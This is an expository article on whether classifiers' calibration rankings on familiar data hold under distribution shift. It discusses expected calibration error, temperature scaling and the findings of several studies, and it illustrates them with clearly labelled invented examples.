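# Whether models that are better calibrated on familiar data stay better calibrated under distribution shift

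## What it means for a calibration ranking to hold under shift

A machine-learning classifier sorts inputs into a fixed set of answers, and most classifiers give a probability with each answer. A classifier is calibrated when these probabilities match how often it is right, so that nine in ten of the answers it gives with a probability of 0.9 are correct. Calibration matters when people act on the probabilities. For example, a clinic may send scans with low probabilities to a radiologist and accept the classifier's diagnosis for the rest, so a wrong diagnosis with a probability of 0.97 would reach the patient unchecked.

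Developers measure calibration on labelled test data, usually from the same source as the training data. The model is then used under different conditions, such as in another hospital, with another camera, or a year later. This change is called distribution shift, and it usually makes calibration worse. A calibration ranking holds under shift if the model that was better calibrated on familiar data is still better calibrated afterwards, even if both models have become less well calibrated. Large studies have reached opposite conclusions about whether rankings hold.

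A hospital might have to choose between two X-ray classifiers that their vendors tested on several thousand labelled scans from a university clinic. Both made the same number of mistakes, but one gave probabilities much closer to its actual success rate. The hospital's own scans come from older machines and a different mix of patients, and nobody has labelled them, so the hospital has only the clinic results to guide its choice. Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021) motivate *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* with a very similar situation, and point out that labelling new data for each new setting may cost too much.

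The public dataset Camelyon17 contains about 450,000 small image patches from lymph-node slides in five Dutch hospitals, and the task is to decide whether a patch contains tumour tissue. *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (2021) trains and validates models on patches from four of the hospitals and tests them on patches from the fifth, which look the most distinctive. Picking the model with the lowest calibration error on the first four hospitals makes sense only if that model also does well on the fifth.

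### Confidence and calibration

The last layer of a neural-network classifier produces one raw score, a logit, for each possible answer. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. The model's answer is the one with the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, explain calibration with a count: out of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct. In symbols, if $\hat{Y}$ is the model's answer, $Y$ the true one and $\hat{P}$ the confidence, perfect calibration means

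$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

No finite test set can check this at every value of $p$. Researchers therefore sort the predictions into bins by confidence and compare two averages within each bin. Expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average size of the gap, weighted by the number of predictions in the bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

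Here $n$ is the number of predictions, $B_m$ is the set of predictions in bin $m$, $\text{acc}$ is the share of them that are correct and $\text{conf}$ is their mean confidence. If a bin holds 200 out of 1,000 predictions, with a mean confidence of 0.95 and 170 correct answers, it adds 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.02 to the total. A lower total means better calibration. With 15 bins, Guo and colleagues typically found values between 0.04 and 0.10 for networks of the time. The number of bins and the size of the test set both bias the estimate, sometimes by enough to change the order of models with similar scores.

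A low ECE does not make a model useful. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, give the extreme case of a model that ignores its input and returns the overall frequency of each class every time. Its calibration is perfect and its answers carry no information. The Brier score does penalise such a model. It averages the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the truth, where the truth $y_{ik}$ is 1 for the correct class of input $i$ and 0 for every other class:

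$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k}\bigl(p_k(x_i) - y_{ik}\bigr)^2$$

Some authors divide the Brier score by the number of classes, which doesn't change the ranking on any one dataset. The score equals uncertainty minus resolution plus reliability. Uncertainty depends only on how common each label is, resolution measures how far the predictions move away from those base rates, and reliability measures calibration error. A ranking by Brier score therefore partly reflects how well the models tell the classes apart, and it can hold under shift for reasons that have little to do with calibration.

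Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, account for accuracy differently. They plot ECE against classification error and look for Pareto-optimal models, meaning those for which no other model in the comparison is both more accurate and better calibrated.

Developers can also repair calibration after training. The usual method is temperature scaling, which divides every logit $z_k$ by one constant $T$ before the softmax, so that the new confidence is

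$$\hat{q} = \max_k \frac{\exp(z_k/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}.$$

A $T$ above 1 flattens the probabilities and a $T$ below 1 sharpens them. Dividing the logits by a positive constant never changes which one is largest, so the answers and the accuracy stay the same. Developers choose the $T$ that makes the correct labels most likely on held-out data. Guo and colleagues used this method to cut ECE from 0.165 to 0.013 for a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes.

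### Familiar data, shifted data and severity

In-distribution (ID) data are held-out test data from the same source as the training or fine-tuning data. Out-of-distribution (OOD) data come from a different source, or from the same source after some alteration, but have the same set of possible answers. Many papers use "OOD" more broadly. Ovadia and colleagues, for instance, distinguish shifted inputs, whose true label is still one of the classes, from inputs that belong to none of the classes, such as house numbers shown to a network trained only on animals and vehicles. No answer is correct for inputs outside the classes, so neither accuracy nor calibration error is meaningful for them.

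Some shifts are natural, meaning they arise from how people collected the data. For models trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, these include a newly collected test set, video frames and hand-drawn sketches of the same objects. Other shifts are synthetic, meaning a program alters the test images. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced the standard synthetic set, ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption to the ImageNet validation images at five levels of severity, making 75 altered copies of the test set. The corruptions cover noise, blur, weather and digital artefacts such as heavy compression. Clean images count as severity 0.

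Researchers can plot each model's ECE against severity grade. A model's decay slope is how fast its curve rises. Two models swap places where their curves cross, so a ranking can hold at severity 1 and fail at severity 3. The grades are rough, because severity 3 on one corruption is not equivalent to severity 3 on another. Hendrycks and Dietterich note, for example, that fog often hides an object more than a change of brightness does. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) also repeats a concern from earlier work that findings on synthetic shifts may not hold on realistic ones.

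### Comparing two rankings

A calibration ranking orders the members of a model pool, which is the set of models or methods that a study compares. The pool may contain different architectures, one architecture trained with different methods, or a single network before and after temperature scaling. A ranking can reverse even in a pool of two. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) reports that recalibrating recent image models on ID data lowers their ECE on clean images and at severities 1 and 2, but that under severe shift the recalibrated version can have a higher ECE than the original.

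For larger pools, researchers rank the models once on ID data and once on shifted data and correlate the two lists. Spearman's rank correlation, for $n$ models without ties, is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two ranks. It equals 1 when the order is the same and −1 when it is exactly reversed, and values near 0 mean that one list tells you little about the other. Some studies use Kendall's tau instead. It takes every pair of models and subtracts the share of pairs that swap places from the share that keep them. Tau has the same range but usually comes out closer to zero, so a tau of 0.4 and a Spearman correlation of 0.4 are not the same result.

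*MVC-Bench* (Sharifdeen, Ahamed and colleagues, 2026) tests this directly on models that match medical images with text. For each model, the researchers ranked seven calibration methods by ECE on an ID dataset, then ranked them again on datasets from elsewhere. For eye disease, the ID dataset was Messidor, a collection of retinal photographs, and the shifted data came from three other collections. They did the same for chest X-rays and tissue slides. Over 30 comparisons, the average Kendall correlation between the two rankings was −0.06. Seventeen correlations were negative and thirteen positive, and none of the positive ones was statistically significant. With only seven methods, a single correlation has to exceed about 0.6 to be significant, so the lack of significant positive results is weak evidence by itself. The near-zero average over 30 comparisons is stronger evidence that the rankings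 don't carry over.

### Where a reversal comes from

Much of what can happen to a ranking follows from two averages, accuracy and mean confidence. Their difference is the signed gap:

$$g = \text{conf} - \text{acc}$$

A positive gap means that the model is overconfident overall, and a negative gap means that it is underconfident.

If a model is overconfident in every bin, each absolute value in the ECE formula equals the bin's mean confidence minus its accuracy. The average of these differences, weighted by bin size, is the mean confidence on the whole test set minus the accuracy, so ECE equals the signed gap $g$. If the model is underconfident in every bin, ECE equals $-g$. If it is overconfident in some bins and underconfident in others, the errors partly cancel in $g$ but not in ECE, so ECE is larger than $|g|$.

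Now move the model to shifted data and mark the new values with a prime. The new gap is $g' = \text{conf}' - \text{acc}'$. Adding and subtracting the ID values gives

$$g' = g + \bigl[(\text{acc} - \text{acc}') - (\text{conf} - \text{conf}')\bigr].$$

The gap under shift is the ID gap plus the fall in accuracy minus the fall in confidence. The term in square brackets is how much the gap widens. If a model's confidence falls exactly as much as its accuracy, this widening is zero and the signed gap stays the same, however much accuracy the model loses.

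Guillory and colleagues build a practical method on the same two averages, mean confidence and accuracy. These are equal in a perfectly calibrated model, but real networks are seldom perfectly calibrated, so the method uses the fall in mean confidence on unlabelled data to estimate the fall in accuracy. The simplest version assumes the two falls are equal, so its error is exactly the amount by which the gap between confidence and accuracy widens under shift.

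For rankings the consequence is simple. Take two models that are overconfident in every bin on both datasets, with ID gaps $g_1 < g_2$ and widenings $w_1$ and $w_2$. Their order holds as long as

$$w_1 - w_2 < g_2 - g_1.$$

If one model has a lower calibration error than another on familiar data, its error can grow more under shift and still remain lower, as long as the extra growth is smaller than its initial lead. A whole ranking holds when every pair of models meets this condition.

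Published figures suggest that this margin can be thin. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) measured 16 image encoders on satellite and aerial photographs, each with a simple trained classifier on top. On clean images their ECE ran from 0.020 to 0.064, a spread of 0.044. Falls in accuracy vary more than that. Among the twelve ImageNet classifiers in a table by Guillory and colleagues, the average fall ranged from 0.20 to 0.26 under natural shifts and from 0.20 to 0.42 under synthetic ones. The two studies used different models and data, so only the orders of magnitude can be compared. Still, each model's confidence would have to track its fall in accuracy quite closely for the gap between confidence and accuracy to widen by the same amount in every model, to within a few hundredths.

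Temperature scaling on in-distribution data brings every model's initial calibration gap close to zero, so the ranking under shift then depends almost entirely on how much each gap widens.

### An invented example with three models

The numbers in this table are invented. All three models have the same ID accuracy, and each model's gap has the same sign in every bin, so ECE equals the size of the gap.

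| Model | ID accuracy | ID confidence | ID ECE | Shifted accuracy | Shifted confidence | Shifted ECE | Widening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.06 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.02 | 0.08 |

From best to worst calibrated, the models rank A, B, C on in-distribution data and C, B, A under shift, a Spearman correlation of −1. Someone who picks the model with the best in-distribution calibration would therefore choose A, the worst calibrated of the three under shift.

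A starts with a calibration gap 0.03 smaller than B's, but the ranking reverses under shift. A's accuracy falls by 0.30 while its confidence falls by only 0.16, so its gap widens by 0.14. That is 0.10 more than B's gap widens, which is over three times A's initial lead.

Model C wins for another reason. Its widening is twice B's, but it begins underconfident, with a signed gap of −0.06, so the shift moves it through zero to +0.02. ECE omits the sign, so B at 0.05 and C at 0.06 look almost equally miscalibrated, even though a shift towards overconfidence will make B worse and at first improve C. C's advantage would disappear under a harsh enough shift. If every widening doubled, C would still lead with 0.10 against B's 0.13, but if every widening tripled, B would lead with 0.17 against C's 0.18.

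Something close to this happened in the satellite experiments. Of the 16 encoders that Lehmann and colleagues compared, Swin-Tiny had the worst ECE on clean images, 0.064, and the larger ViT-L/16 had the best, 0.020. Under simulated cloud at severity 3, Swin-Tiny had the best ECE of all, 0.09, while ViT-L/16 had 0.21. Part of the explanation seems to be the same as for model C. Temperature scaling fitted on clean images raised Swin-Tiny's ECE under that cloud by about 0.07. Nearly all the encoders were overconfident there, so the scaling had probably increased Swin-Tiny's confidence, which would mean it was underconfident on clean images. But even after scaling, Swin-Tiny's ECE under cloud is about 0.16 and ViT-L/16's is about 0.22, so roughly half of Swin-Tiny's lead remains unexplained.

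### Worse calibration, a changed order and a new winner

Papers on calibration under shift make three different claims, often within a few lines of one another. One is that every model's calibration gets worse. Another is that the models keep the same calibration ranking. Some papers claim only that the model that is best calibrated on in-distribution data is still the best calibrated after the shift.

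If every model's calibration gets worse under shift, their ranking may or may not change. Every ECE in a pool could double, for example, and the ranking would stay the same. The ranking can also reverse without every model getting worse. In the invented example, C improves while A and B get worse, and Minderer and colleagues describe real underconfident networks whose ECE falls as corruption grows.

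The best-calibrated model can stay the best under shift even when the ranking below it changes a good deal. In the satellite image results, ViT-L/16 was the best calibrated both on clean images and under motion blur at severity 3, where its ECE was 0.04. The encoder TerraMind fell from seventh on clean images, with an ECE of 0.027, to a tie for last under the blur, with an ECE of 0.22.

A rank correlation gives every place in the ranking equal weight. If only the top two of 16 models swap places under shift, Spearman's coefficient is still 0.997, but a buyer who followed the ID ranking does not have the best-calibrated model. How much this matters depends on how far apart the two models are in calibration, which ranks do not show. The correlation can also be low while the best model stays the same, if the order changes further down. To choose one model, a reader needs to know whether the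 top of the list is stable, whereas dropping the worst half of a long list before further testing depends on the order as a whole.

Ovadia and colleagues report as separate findings that uncertainty estimates get worse with shift whatever the method, and that better calibration on ID data does not usually carry over to shifted data. Minderer and colleagues report that the top of the ranking held: the models with the best ID calibration were also the best calibrated on a range of OOD datasets, and the Pareto-optimal models stayed Pareto-optimal. Ovadia and colleagues mostly compared methods for estimating uncertainty on a fixed network, while Minderer and colleagues compared families of architectures.

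## 2019: A comparison of uncertainty methods finds that good calibration does not carry over

In 2017, Guo and colleagues found that recent neural networks were overconfident, while older and smaller ones were not. On CIFAR-100, the mean confidence of LeNet, a five-layer network from the 1990s, closely matched its accuracy, but that of a 110-layer network was well above its accuracy. ECE also grew as they made a network deeper or wider. They thought this happened because a large network soon classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, after which training can reduce the loss further only by pushing the probabilities up. Temperature scaling removed most of the calibration error in a fraction of a second, and on images it beat every more complex method they tried.

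Temperature scaling also removed most of the differences between networks. The five networks that Guo and colleagues tested on CIFAR-100 had ECEs from 0.049 to 0.165 before scaling and from 0.010 to 0.023 afterwards, and LeNet dropped from first place to fourth. An in-distribution ranking can therefore depend heavily on whether the networks have been temperature-scaled. Guo and colleagues assumed that the training, validation and test data all came from the same distribution, so their results did not show how well the improvement would hold once the data changed.

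### Seven methods on one network

Ovadia and colleagues, a team at Google and DeepMind, asked in 2019 whether calibration on ordinary test data carries over to shifted data. Their model pool consisted of seven ways to get probabilities out of much the same network. Two of them were the plain network and the plain network with temperature scaling, fitted on clean validation data. The other five average several predictions for each input:

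- An ensemble averages ten networks, trained on the same data from different random starting weights.
- Dropout switches off random units in a single network, runs it many times and averages the results.
- Stochastic variational inference (SVI) learns a distribution of possible values for each weight, then averages over networks drawn from those distributions.
- Last-layer dropout and last-layer SVI apply the same ideas to the final layer only, which is cheaper.

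The networks' predictions are averaged because networks that agree on familiar inputs often disagree on unfamiliar ones. Averaging conflicting predictions lowers confidence, so confidence should fall as the data shift.

Ovadia and colleagues used one architecture per dataset, including a 20-layer residual network for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and a 50-layer one for ImageNet. They tested both networks on 16 types of corruption at five severities, for a total of 80 corrupted copies of each test set. They also rotated and shifted the handwritten digits in MNIST. To imitate shift in Criteo's dataset of 37 million online advertisements, where the task is to predict clicks, they replaced some categorical entries with random ones.

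The text experiment is less useful here. The classifier learned ten newsgroup topics, and the "shifted" posts came from ten others, so calibration error has no meaning for those posts.

Ovadia and colleagues concluded that better calibration and accuracy on ordinary test data "does not usually translate" to better calibration under shift. On both sets of photographs, the methods had similarly low ECEs when the shift was small, but the ensemble became the best calibrated as the shift grew. The ensemble's extra parameters do not seem to explain this, because single networks with twice as many filters were no better calibrated under medium or heavy corruption.

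### From mild to severe corruption

An appendix gives quartiles of each method's ECE over the corrupted versions of each dataset. The 25th percentile roughly corresponds to a method's ECE under mild shift, and the 75th percentile to its ECE under severe shift.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 25th | CIFAR-10, 75th | ImageNet, 25th | ImageNet, 75th | Ad clicks, 25th | Ad clicks, 75th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
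| Plain network | 0.057 | 0.288 | 0.057 | 0.164 | 0.041 | 0.135 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.022 | 0.180 | 0.031 | 0.129 | 0.055 | 0.149 |
| Ensemble | 0.031 | 0.110 | 0.022 | 0.053 | 0.044 | 0.141 |
| Dropout | 0.021 | 0.174 | 0.017 | 0.109 | 0.043 | 0.116 |
| Last-layer dropout | 0.069 | 0.292 | 0.034 | 0.123 | 0.052 | 0.136 |
| SVI | 0.029 | 0.187 | – | – | 0.254 | 0.254 |
| Last-layer SVI | 0.058 | 0.275 | 0.065 | 0.148 | 0.066 | 0.162 |

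On CIFAR-10, temperature scaling's ECE is 0.009 lower than the ensemble's in the first column and 0.070 higher in the second. It rises by 0.158 between the two columns, twice as much as the ensemble's. On ImageNet, the ensemble already has the lower ECE under mild shift, and the gap grows from 0.009 to 0.076.

Ovadia and colleagues did not calculate rank correlations, but the table has the data needed to do so. Spearman's correlation between the 25th and 75th percentile columns is 0.75 on CIFAR-10, 0.83 on ImageNet and 0.93 on the ad-click data, so the methods mostly keep their order. On CIFAR-10, the ensemble moves from fourth place to first, and no other method moves by more than one place. Without the ensemble, the correlation would be 0.94. On ImageNet, the changes are three swaps between neighbouring methods.

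However, the top-ranked method changes between mild and severe shift on all three datasets. On both sets of photographs, dropout ranks first under mild shift and the ensemble ranks first under severe shift. On ad clicks, the plain network ranks first under mild shift and dropout ranks first under severe shift. Someone could have used the mild-shift ranking to rule out the worst methods, but not to pick the best one.

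These correlations are rough. Only the ad-click correlation is significant at the usual 5% level, which requires a correlation of about 0.79 with seven methods and about 0.89 with six. Even that result is partly due to SVI, which failed to train properly on the ad data and is far below the other methods in both columns. Some of the changes at the top also involve tiny initial differences. On CIFAR-10, dropout's initial lead over temperature scaling is 0.001.

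A more serious limit is that both columns describe shifted data, so the correlations compare mild shift with severe shift. A ranking on clean images could differ from both. Each method also has its own quartiles, so the 25th percentiles for dropout and the ensemble may come from different corruptions.

The table also supports only part of what Ovadia and colleagues wrote about temperature scaling. In a January 2020 blog post, Jasper Snoek and Zachary Nado, who co-wrote the paper, warned that scaling "often made things worse" on shifted data. The scaled network does have a higher ECE than the plain one in both ad-click columns, but it is better than the plain one in every column for corrupted photographs. The paper also concludes that methods which average over several networks or sets of weights significantly outperform temperature scaling as shift grows. On CIFAR-10 this is clearly true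 only of the ensemble. At the 75th percentile, dropout is 0.006 better than temperature scaling, SVI is 0.007 worse, and both last-layer methods are much worse.

### From clean images to corrupted ones

Later papers also give figures for clean images. In *Improving model calibration with accuracy versus uncertainty optimization*, Krishnan and Tickoo (2020) reused the predictions released by Ovadia and colleagues. They also tried two repairs on the plain CIFAR-10 network, both of which penalize correct answers given with high uncertainty and wrong answers given with low uncertainty. One applies the penalty during training, and the other uses it after ordinary training to choose a temperature on held-out images. The table gives the mean ECE over the 16 corruptions, with severity 0 for clean images.

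| Version of the network | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.046 | 0.098 | 0.139 | 0.183 | 0.236 | 0.315 |
| Temperature chosen afterwards | 0.021 | 0.043 | 0.073 | 0.118 | 0.150 | 0.277 |
| Penalty during training | 0.034 | 0.057 | 0.084 | 0.114 | 0.143 | 0.232 |

The two repaired versions swap places between severity 2 and severity 3. The one with a fitted temperature has the lower ECE on clean images, by 0.013, and the higher ECE at severity 5, by 0.045. At severities 3 and 4 they are so close that choosing the wrong one would cost less than 0.01. The plain network stays last throughout. (Some later methods for large pretrained image models make a similar trade, giving up some calibration on familiar data to gain more under shift.)

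A larger comparison shows the same pattern. *Exploring Covariate and Concept Shift for Detection and Confidence Calibration* (Tian, Shen and colleagues, 2021) tested eight methods on a wide 28-layer network, using clean and corrupted CIFAR images. One of the methods, SNGP, modifies the network to lower its confidence on inputs unlike the training data. Temperature scaling was far better calibrated than SNGP on clean CIFAR-10 images, with an ECE of 0.003 against 0.018, but worse on corrupted images, with 0.107 against 0.090.

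The rank correlation between clean and corrupted ECE on CIFAR-10 is 0.50 across all eight methods. It is 0.90 without the three that only adjust the outputs of a trained network, namely temperature scaling and two related methods with more parameters. On CIFAR-100, the correlation is 0.90 with all eight methods, probably because temperature scaling changed little there, lowering the clean ECE only from 0.035 to 0.033. Tian and colleagues took the SNGP figures from an earlier paper, so some of the differences may come from separate training runs.

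*A Geometric Perspective towards Neural Calibration via Sensitivity Decomposition* (2021) has a table for the same architecture with five established baselines, none of them after-the-fact methods of this kind. They are an ensemble, SNGP, dropout, the plain network, and DUQ, another single-network method meant to detect unfamiliar inputs. On CIFAR-10, their calibration ranking follows that order on both clean and corrupted images. On CIFAR-100, the ensemble and SNGP swap places between clean and corrupted images, and the other three keep their ranks.

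Five methods is a small sample, but together these results suggest a narrower version of the 2019 conclusion. Calibration on clean data is a poor guide to calibration under shift when some of the methods have been tuned to be well calibrated on clean data. When the methods differ only in how the network is trained or how many predictions it averages, their ranking may hold quite well under shift. All of these comparisons keep the architecture fixed.

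### Handwritten digits

The most striking reversal in the 2019 paper was on MNIST, its simplest dataset. SVI had the lowest accuracy of all the methods on ordinary digits, but it had the best Brier score by a wide margin when the digits were strongly rotated or displaced. Under shift, temperature scaling did worse than every method except the plain network.

The Brier score reflects accuracy as well as calibration, but Ovadia and colleagues found that the methods' accuracies on the shifted digits were hard to tell apart. SVI's better score must therefore come mostly from its probabilities. SVI gave the lowest confidence overall, and its high-confidence predictions were right more often than those of the other methods, so it made far fewer confident mistakes.

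This argument against calibration rankings is weaker than it first appears. SVI was last in accuracy on the clean digits, but not necessarily in calibration. Ovadia and colleagues also warn that the order of methods on MNIST does not reflect the order on their other datasets. SVI was the worst method on ad clicks, and they could not get it to work on ImageNet. Krishnan and Tickoo later got it to work there by starting from the weights of a trained network. At severity 5, their version had a mean ECE of 0.119, between the ensemble's 0.088 and dropout's 0.153.

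### Why a fitted temperature stops fitting

Write $z_{ik}$ for the logit of class $k$ on input $i$, $q_{ik}$ for the corresponding probability after scaling, and $y_i$ for the correct class. Setting the derivative of the validation labels' log-likelihood to zero gives the condition that the fitted temperature $T$ satisfies:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} z_{i,y_i} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\sum_{k} q_{ik}\, z_{ik}$$

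The left side is the average logit of the correct class. The right side is the value this average would have if the scaled probabilities were accurate. Raising $T$ flattens the probabilities, which lowers the right side, so fitting a temperature means adjusting $T$ until the two sides are equal.

When the images are corrupted, the network makes more mistakes, so the correct class more often has a low logit and the left-hand side falls. The right-hand side contains no labels, and it falls only to the extent that the logits move closer together. If the right-hand side falls less than the left, the old $T$ is too small and the network is overconfident again. How far each side falls depends on the network and the corruption, and the clean validation data contain no information about it.

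Two networks that temperature scaling makes equally well calibrated on clean data can still differ under corruption, as an invented two-class example shows. Suppose the winning logit always exceeds the losing one by a margin $m$, so the confidence at temperature $T$ is $1/(1+e^{-m/T})$. Networks D and E are both 88% accurate on clean images, with margins of 4 and 6. Temperatures of 2 and 3 bring both to a confidence of 0.88, so both have an ECE of about zero. Corruption then lowers both accuracies to 60%, but D's margin only shrinks to 3 while E's shrinks to 2. D now has a confidence of 0.82 and an ECE of 0.22, while E has a confidence of 0.66 and an ECE of 0.06.

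The ImageNet results are similar. Temperature scaling lowers the plain network's ECE by 0.026 at the 25th percentile, 0.030 at the median and 0.035 at the 75th percentile, so the whole curve moves down by about 0.03 and its slope barely changes. On CIFAR-10, the reductions at the same points are 0.035, 0.078 and 0.108, which flatten the curve, but not enough to match the ensemble.

*A Geometric Perspective towards Neural Calibration via Sensitivity Decomposition* offers a reason why the logits shrink too little. The last layer computes each logit from an image vector and a class vector, by multiplying their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. In a plain network trained on CIFAR-100, adding noise to the images changed the angles but barely changed the length of the image vector. Confidence depends on both, so it fell less than accuracy did. Across four networks and three kinds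 of noise, ECE during training tended to rise with the image vector's length. That is only a correlation, but it fits the behaviour of temperature scaling, which has the same effect as dividing every image vector by one constant. If the lengths hardly differ between clean and noisy images, this division cannot create a difference.

The ensemble probably also benefits from starting out underconfident. According to *Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts* (2022), the best temperature for ImageNet ensembles is below 1, which means that they are underconfident on clean images. A shift towards overconfidence would then improve an ensemble's calibration at first, as with the underconfident model C in the previous section. Krishnan and Tickoo's figures are consistent with this. On ImageNet, the correlation between ECE and severity, from clean images up to severity 5, was exactly 1 for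 the plain network, temperature scaling and dropout. For the ensemble it was 0.6, so its ECE did not rise at every step.

Researchers disagree about whether the problem is using a single constant or fitting it on clean data. Chakraborty, Fillioux and colleagues (2026), in *Quantile-Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration*, attribute it to the single constant. They find that the largest gaps between confidence and accuracy usually occur among a network's least confident predictions, but move to the middle of the range when some classes are much rarer than others. Their method therefore sets a temperature for each prediction based on where its confidence would rank among those on the validation data. They argue that corruption changes the level of confidence more than the order of the predictions, so a rule based on rank should keep working under more corruption.

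*Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift* (2021) keeps temperature scaling's single constant but fits it on different data. The method makes several copies of the calibration images with increasing amounts of an artificial corruption, and picks the copy on which the network's confidences are distributed most like those on the shifted test images. A temperature fitted on that copy gave reliable confidence under shift, even though the artificial corruption was of a different type from the one in the test images. This suggests that fitting on clean data is a bigger problem than using a single constant. The method needs no labels for the shifted images, but it needs the images, which a developer may not have when choosing between models before deployment.

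## 2021: Across architectures, the best-calibrated models stay best

The 2019 comparison and its follow-ups varied the method of getting probabilities out of a fixed network, whereas Minderer and colleagues compared different networks. They tested about 30 image classifiers from eight families, seven of which are analysed in the main text. A family is one architecture, trained one way, in several sizes. They wanted to know whether accurate recent networks were still as badly calibrated as the ones Guo and colleagues tested in 2017, and found that several were well calibrated. The families that were best calibrated on ImageNet were also best calibrated on shifted images. Within most families, though, the models that were better calibrated on ImageNet were worse calibrated on shifted images.

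### Seven families of image classifiers

Convolutional networks, which pass small filters across the whole image, were the standard design for most of the 2010s. Two of the seven families, MLP-Mixer and ViT, are not convolutional.

| Family | Architecture | Training before ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| MLP-Mixer | Fully connected layers only | Large labelled image collections |
| ViT | Transformer, a design first used for text | Large labelled image collections |
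| BiT | Convolutional (ResNet) | Large labelled image collections |
| ResNeXt-WSL | Convolutional (ResNeXt) | Social media images with their hashtags |
| SimCLR | Convolutional (ResNet) | Images without labels |
| CLIP | ResNet or transformer | Images paired with text |
| AlexNet | Convolutional, from 2012 | None |

All the models except CLIP had their final training on ImageNet. CLIP classifies an image by comparing it with the names of the classes, so ImageNet isn't quite in-distribution data for CLIP.

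Minderer and colleagues used ImageNet-C at all five severities for synthetic shift, and three other datasets for natural shift. ImageNetV2 contains 10,000 new photographs collected by closely following the original ImageNet procedure. ImageNet-R contains 30,000 drawings, cartoons, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects. ImageNet-A contains 7,500 images that people can classify, but which its makers picked because a 50-layer ResNet got them wrong. The last two sets each include only 200 of the 1,000 classes, so the researchers dropped the logits of the other 800 before calculating anything.

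They measured each model's ECE before and after temperature scaling, using 100 bins with equal numbers of predictions. They fitted the temperature on 20% of the ImageNet validation images and tested on the other 80%. They also excluded corrupted copies of the fitting images from the ImageNet-C tests.

### Which families lead

On clean images, MLP-Mixer, ViT and BiT had high accuracy and a low ECE. Before temperature scaling, they were hard to rank because their points overlapped on a plot of ECE against classification error. After scaling, ECE at a given accuracy was lower for ViT and MLP-Mixer than for BiT, and lower for BiT than for SimCLR and ResNeXt-WSL.

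The amount of pretraining data does not explain this order. Minderer and colleagues pretrained BiT models on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images and compared them on ImageNet. After temperature scaling, the ECE of the smallest model was 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185, and that of a larger one was 0.0272, 0.0311 and 0.0236. Accuracy improved with more data, but BiT's place in the order, between SimCLR and the two leading families, did not change. Minderer and colleagues suspect that the architecture matters, particularly whether the network has convolutions, but did not test this directly.

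As the corruption grew more severe, the ECE of ViT and MLP-Mixer rose more slowly than that of the other families, both before and after scaling. These two families also started with lower ECE, so the others could not overtake them. The results on the three natural shifts were largely the same. Minderer and colleagues concluded that it is reasonable to hope that a model well calibrated on ImageNet will also be well calibrated on unforeseen data.

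Minderer and colleagues knew that this seemed to contradict the 2019 result. They attribute the difference to the earlier study comparing recalibration methods, while theirs compared families of models. That description is a little loose, since temperature scaling was the only one of the seven methods in 2019 that recalibrated a trained network. But it fits the earlier results, because the rankings that did not hold under shift were mostly between methods tuned for calibration on clean data and methods without such tuning. In each of Minderer and colleagues' comparisons, either every model had a fitted temperature or none had.

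### Larger models start behind and finish ahead

Within most families, larger models had a slightly higher ECE than smaller ones on clean images. As the images became more corrupted, the larger models' ECE and classification error grew more slowly. This order reversed in most families, especially after temperature scaling, so that larger models were better calibrated under severe corruption. In the ResNeXt-WSL family, however, larger models were more accurate and better calibrated even on clean images. Minderer and colleagues did not investigate why.

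The study's results therefore suggest that someone choosing between a ViT and a BiT model could rely on their calibration ranking on clean ImageNet images. That ranking would mislead someone choosing between a small and a large ViT, because the small one is better calibrated on clean images but worse calibrated under heavy corruption.

However, the differences in ECE between model sizes are small. On ImageNet, ViT-B/32 had an ECE of 0.010 and an error rate of 0.194, while the much larger ViT-H/14 had an ECE of 0.017 and an error rate of 0.118. ViT-B/32 could lose its 0.007 lead in ECE under distribution shift if its calibration worsened only slightly faster than ViT-H/14's.

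### Models that only look better calibrated under shift

The EfficientNet-NoisyStudent family, in the appendix, was an exception. Its ECE fell as corruption increased because it was underconfident on clean images, like model C in the invented example.

Minderer and colleagues argue that these models are biased towards one level of shift and miscalibrated at the others, rather than better calibrated under shift in general. After temperature scaling on clean images, the ECE of EfficientNet-NoisyStudent rose with corruption, as it did for the other models.

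They thought the cause was label smoothing, a training technique that lowers the target probability for the correct class slightly from 1 and spreads the rest over all the classes. This makes the network less confident. EfficientNet-NoisyStudent was the only family in the comparison trained this way. To check, they trained versions of one EfficientNet network with five amounts of smoothing, from none to 0.9, and tested them on ImageNet-C. Without temperature scaling, the best-calibrated version always had some smoothing, but the best amount depended on the severity of the corruption. After scaling, the version without smoothing had the lowest ECE at all five severities.

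The ranking of models changed with the severity of the shift, but the top of the ranking became stable once every model had been temperature-scaled. In the 2019 comparison, temperature scaling was instead one of the methods being ranked.

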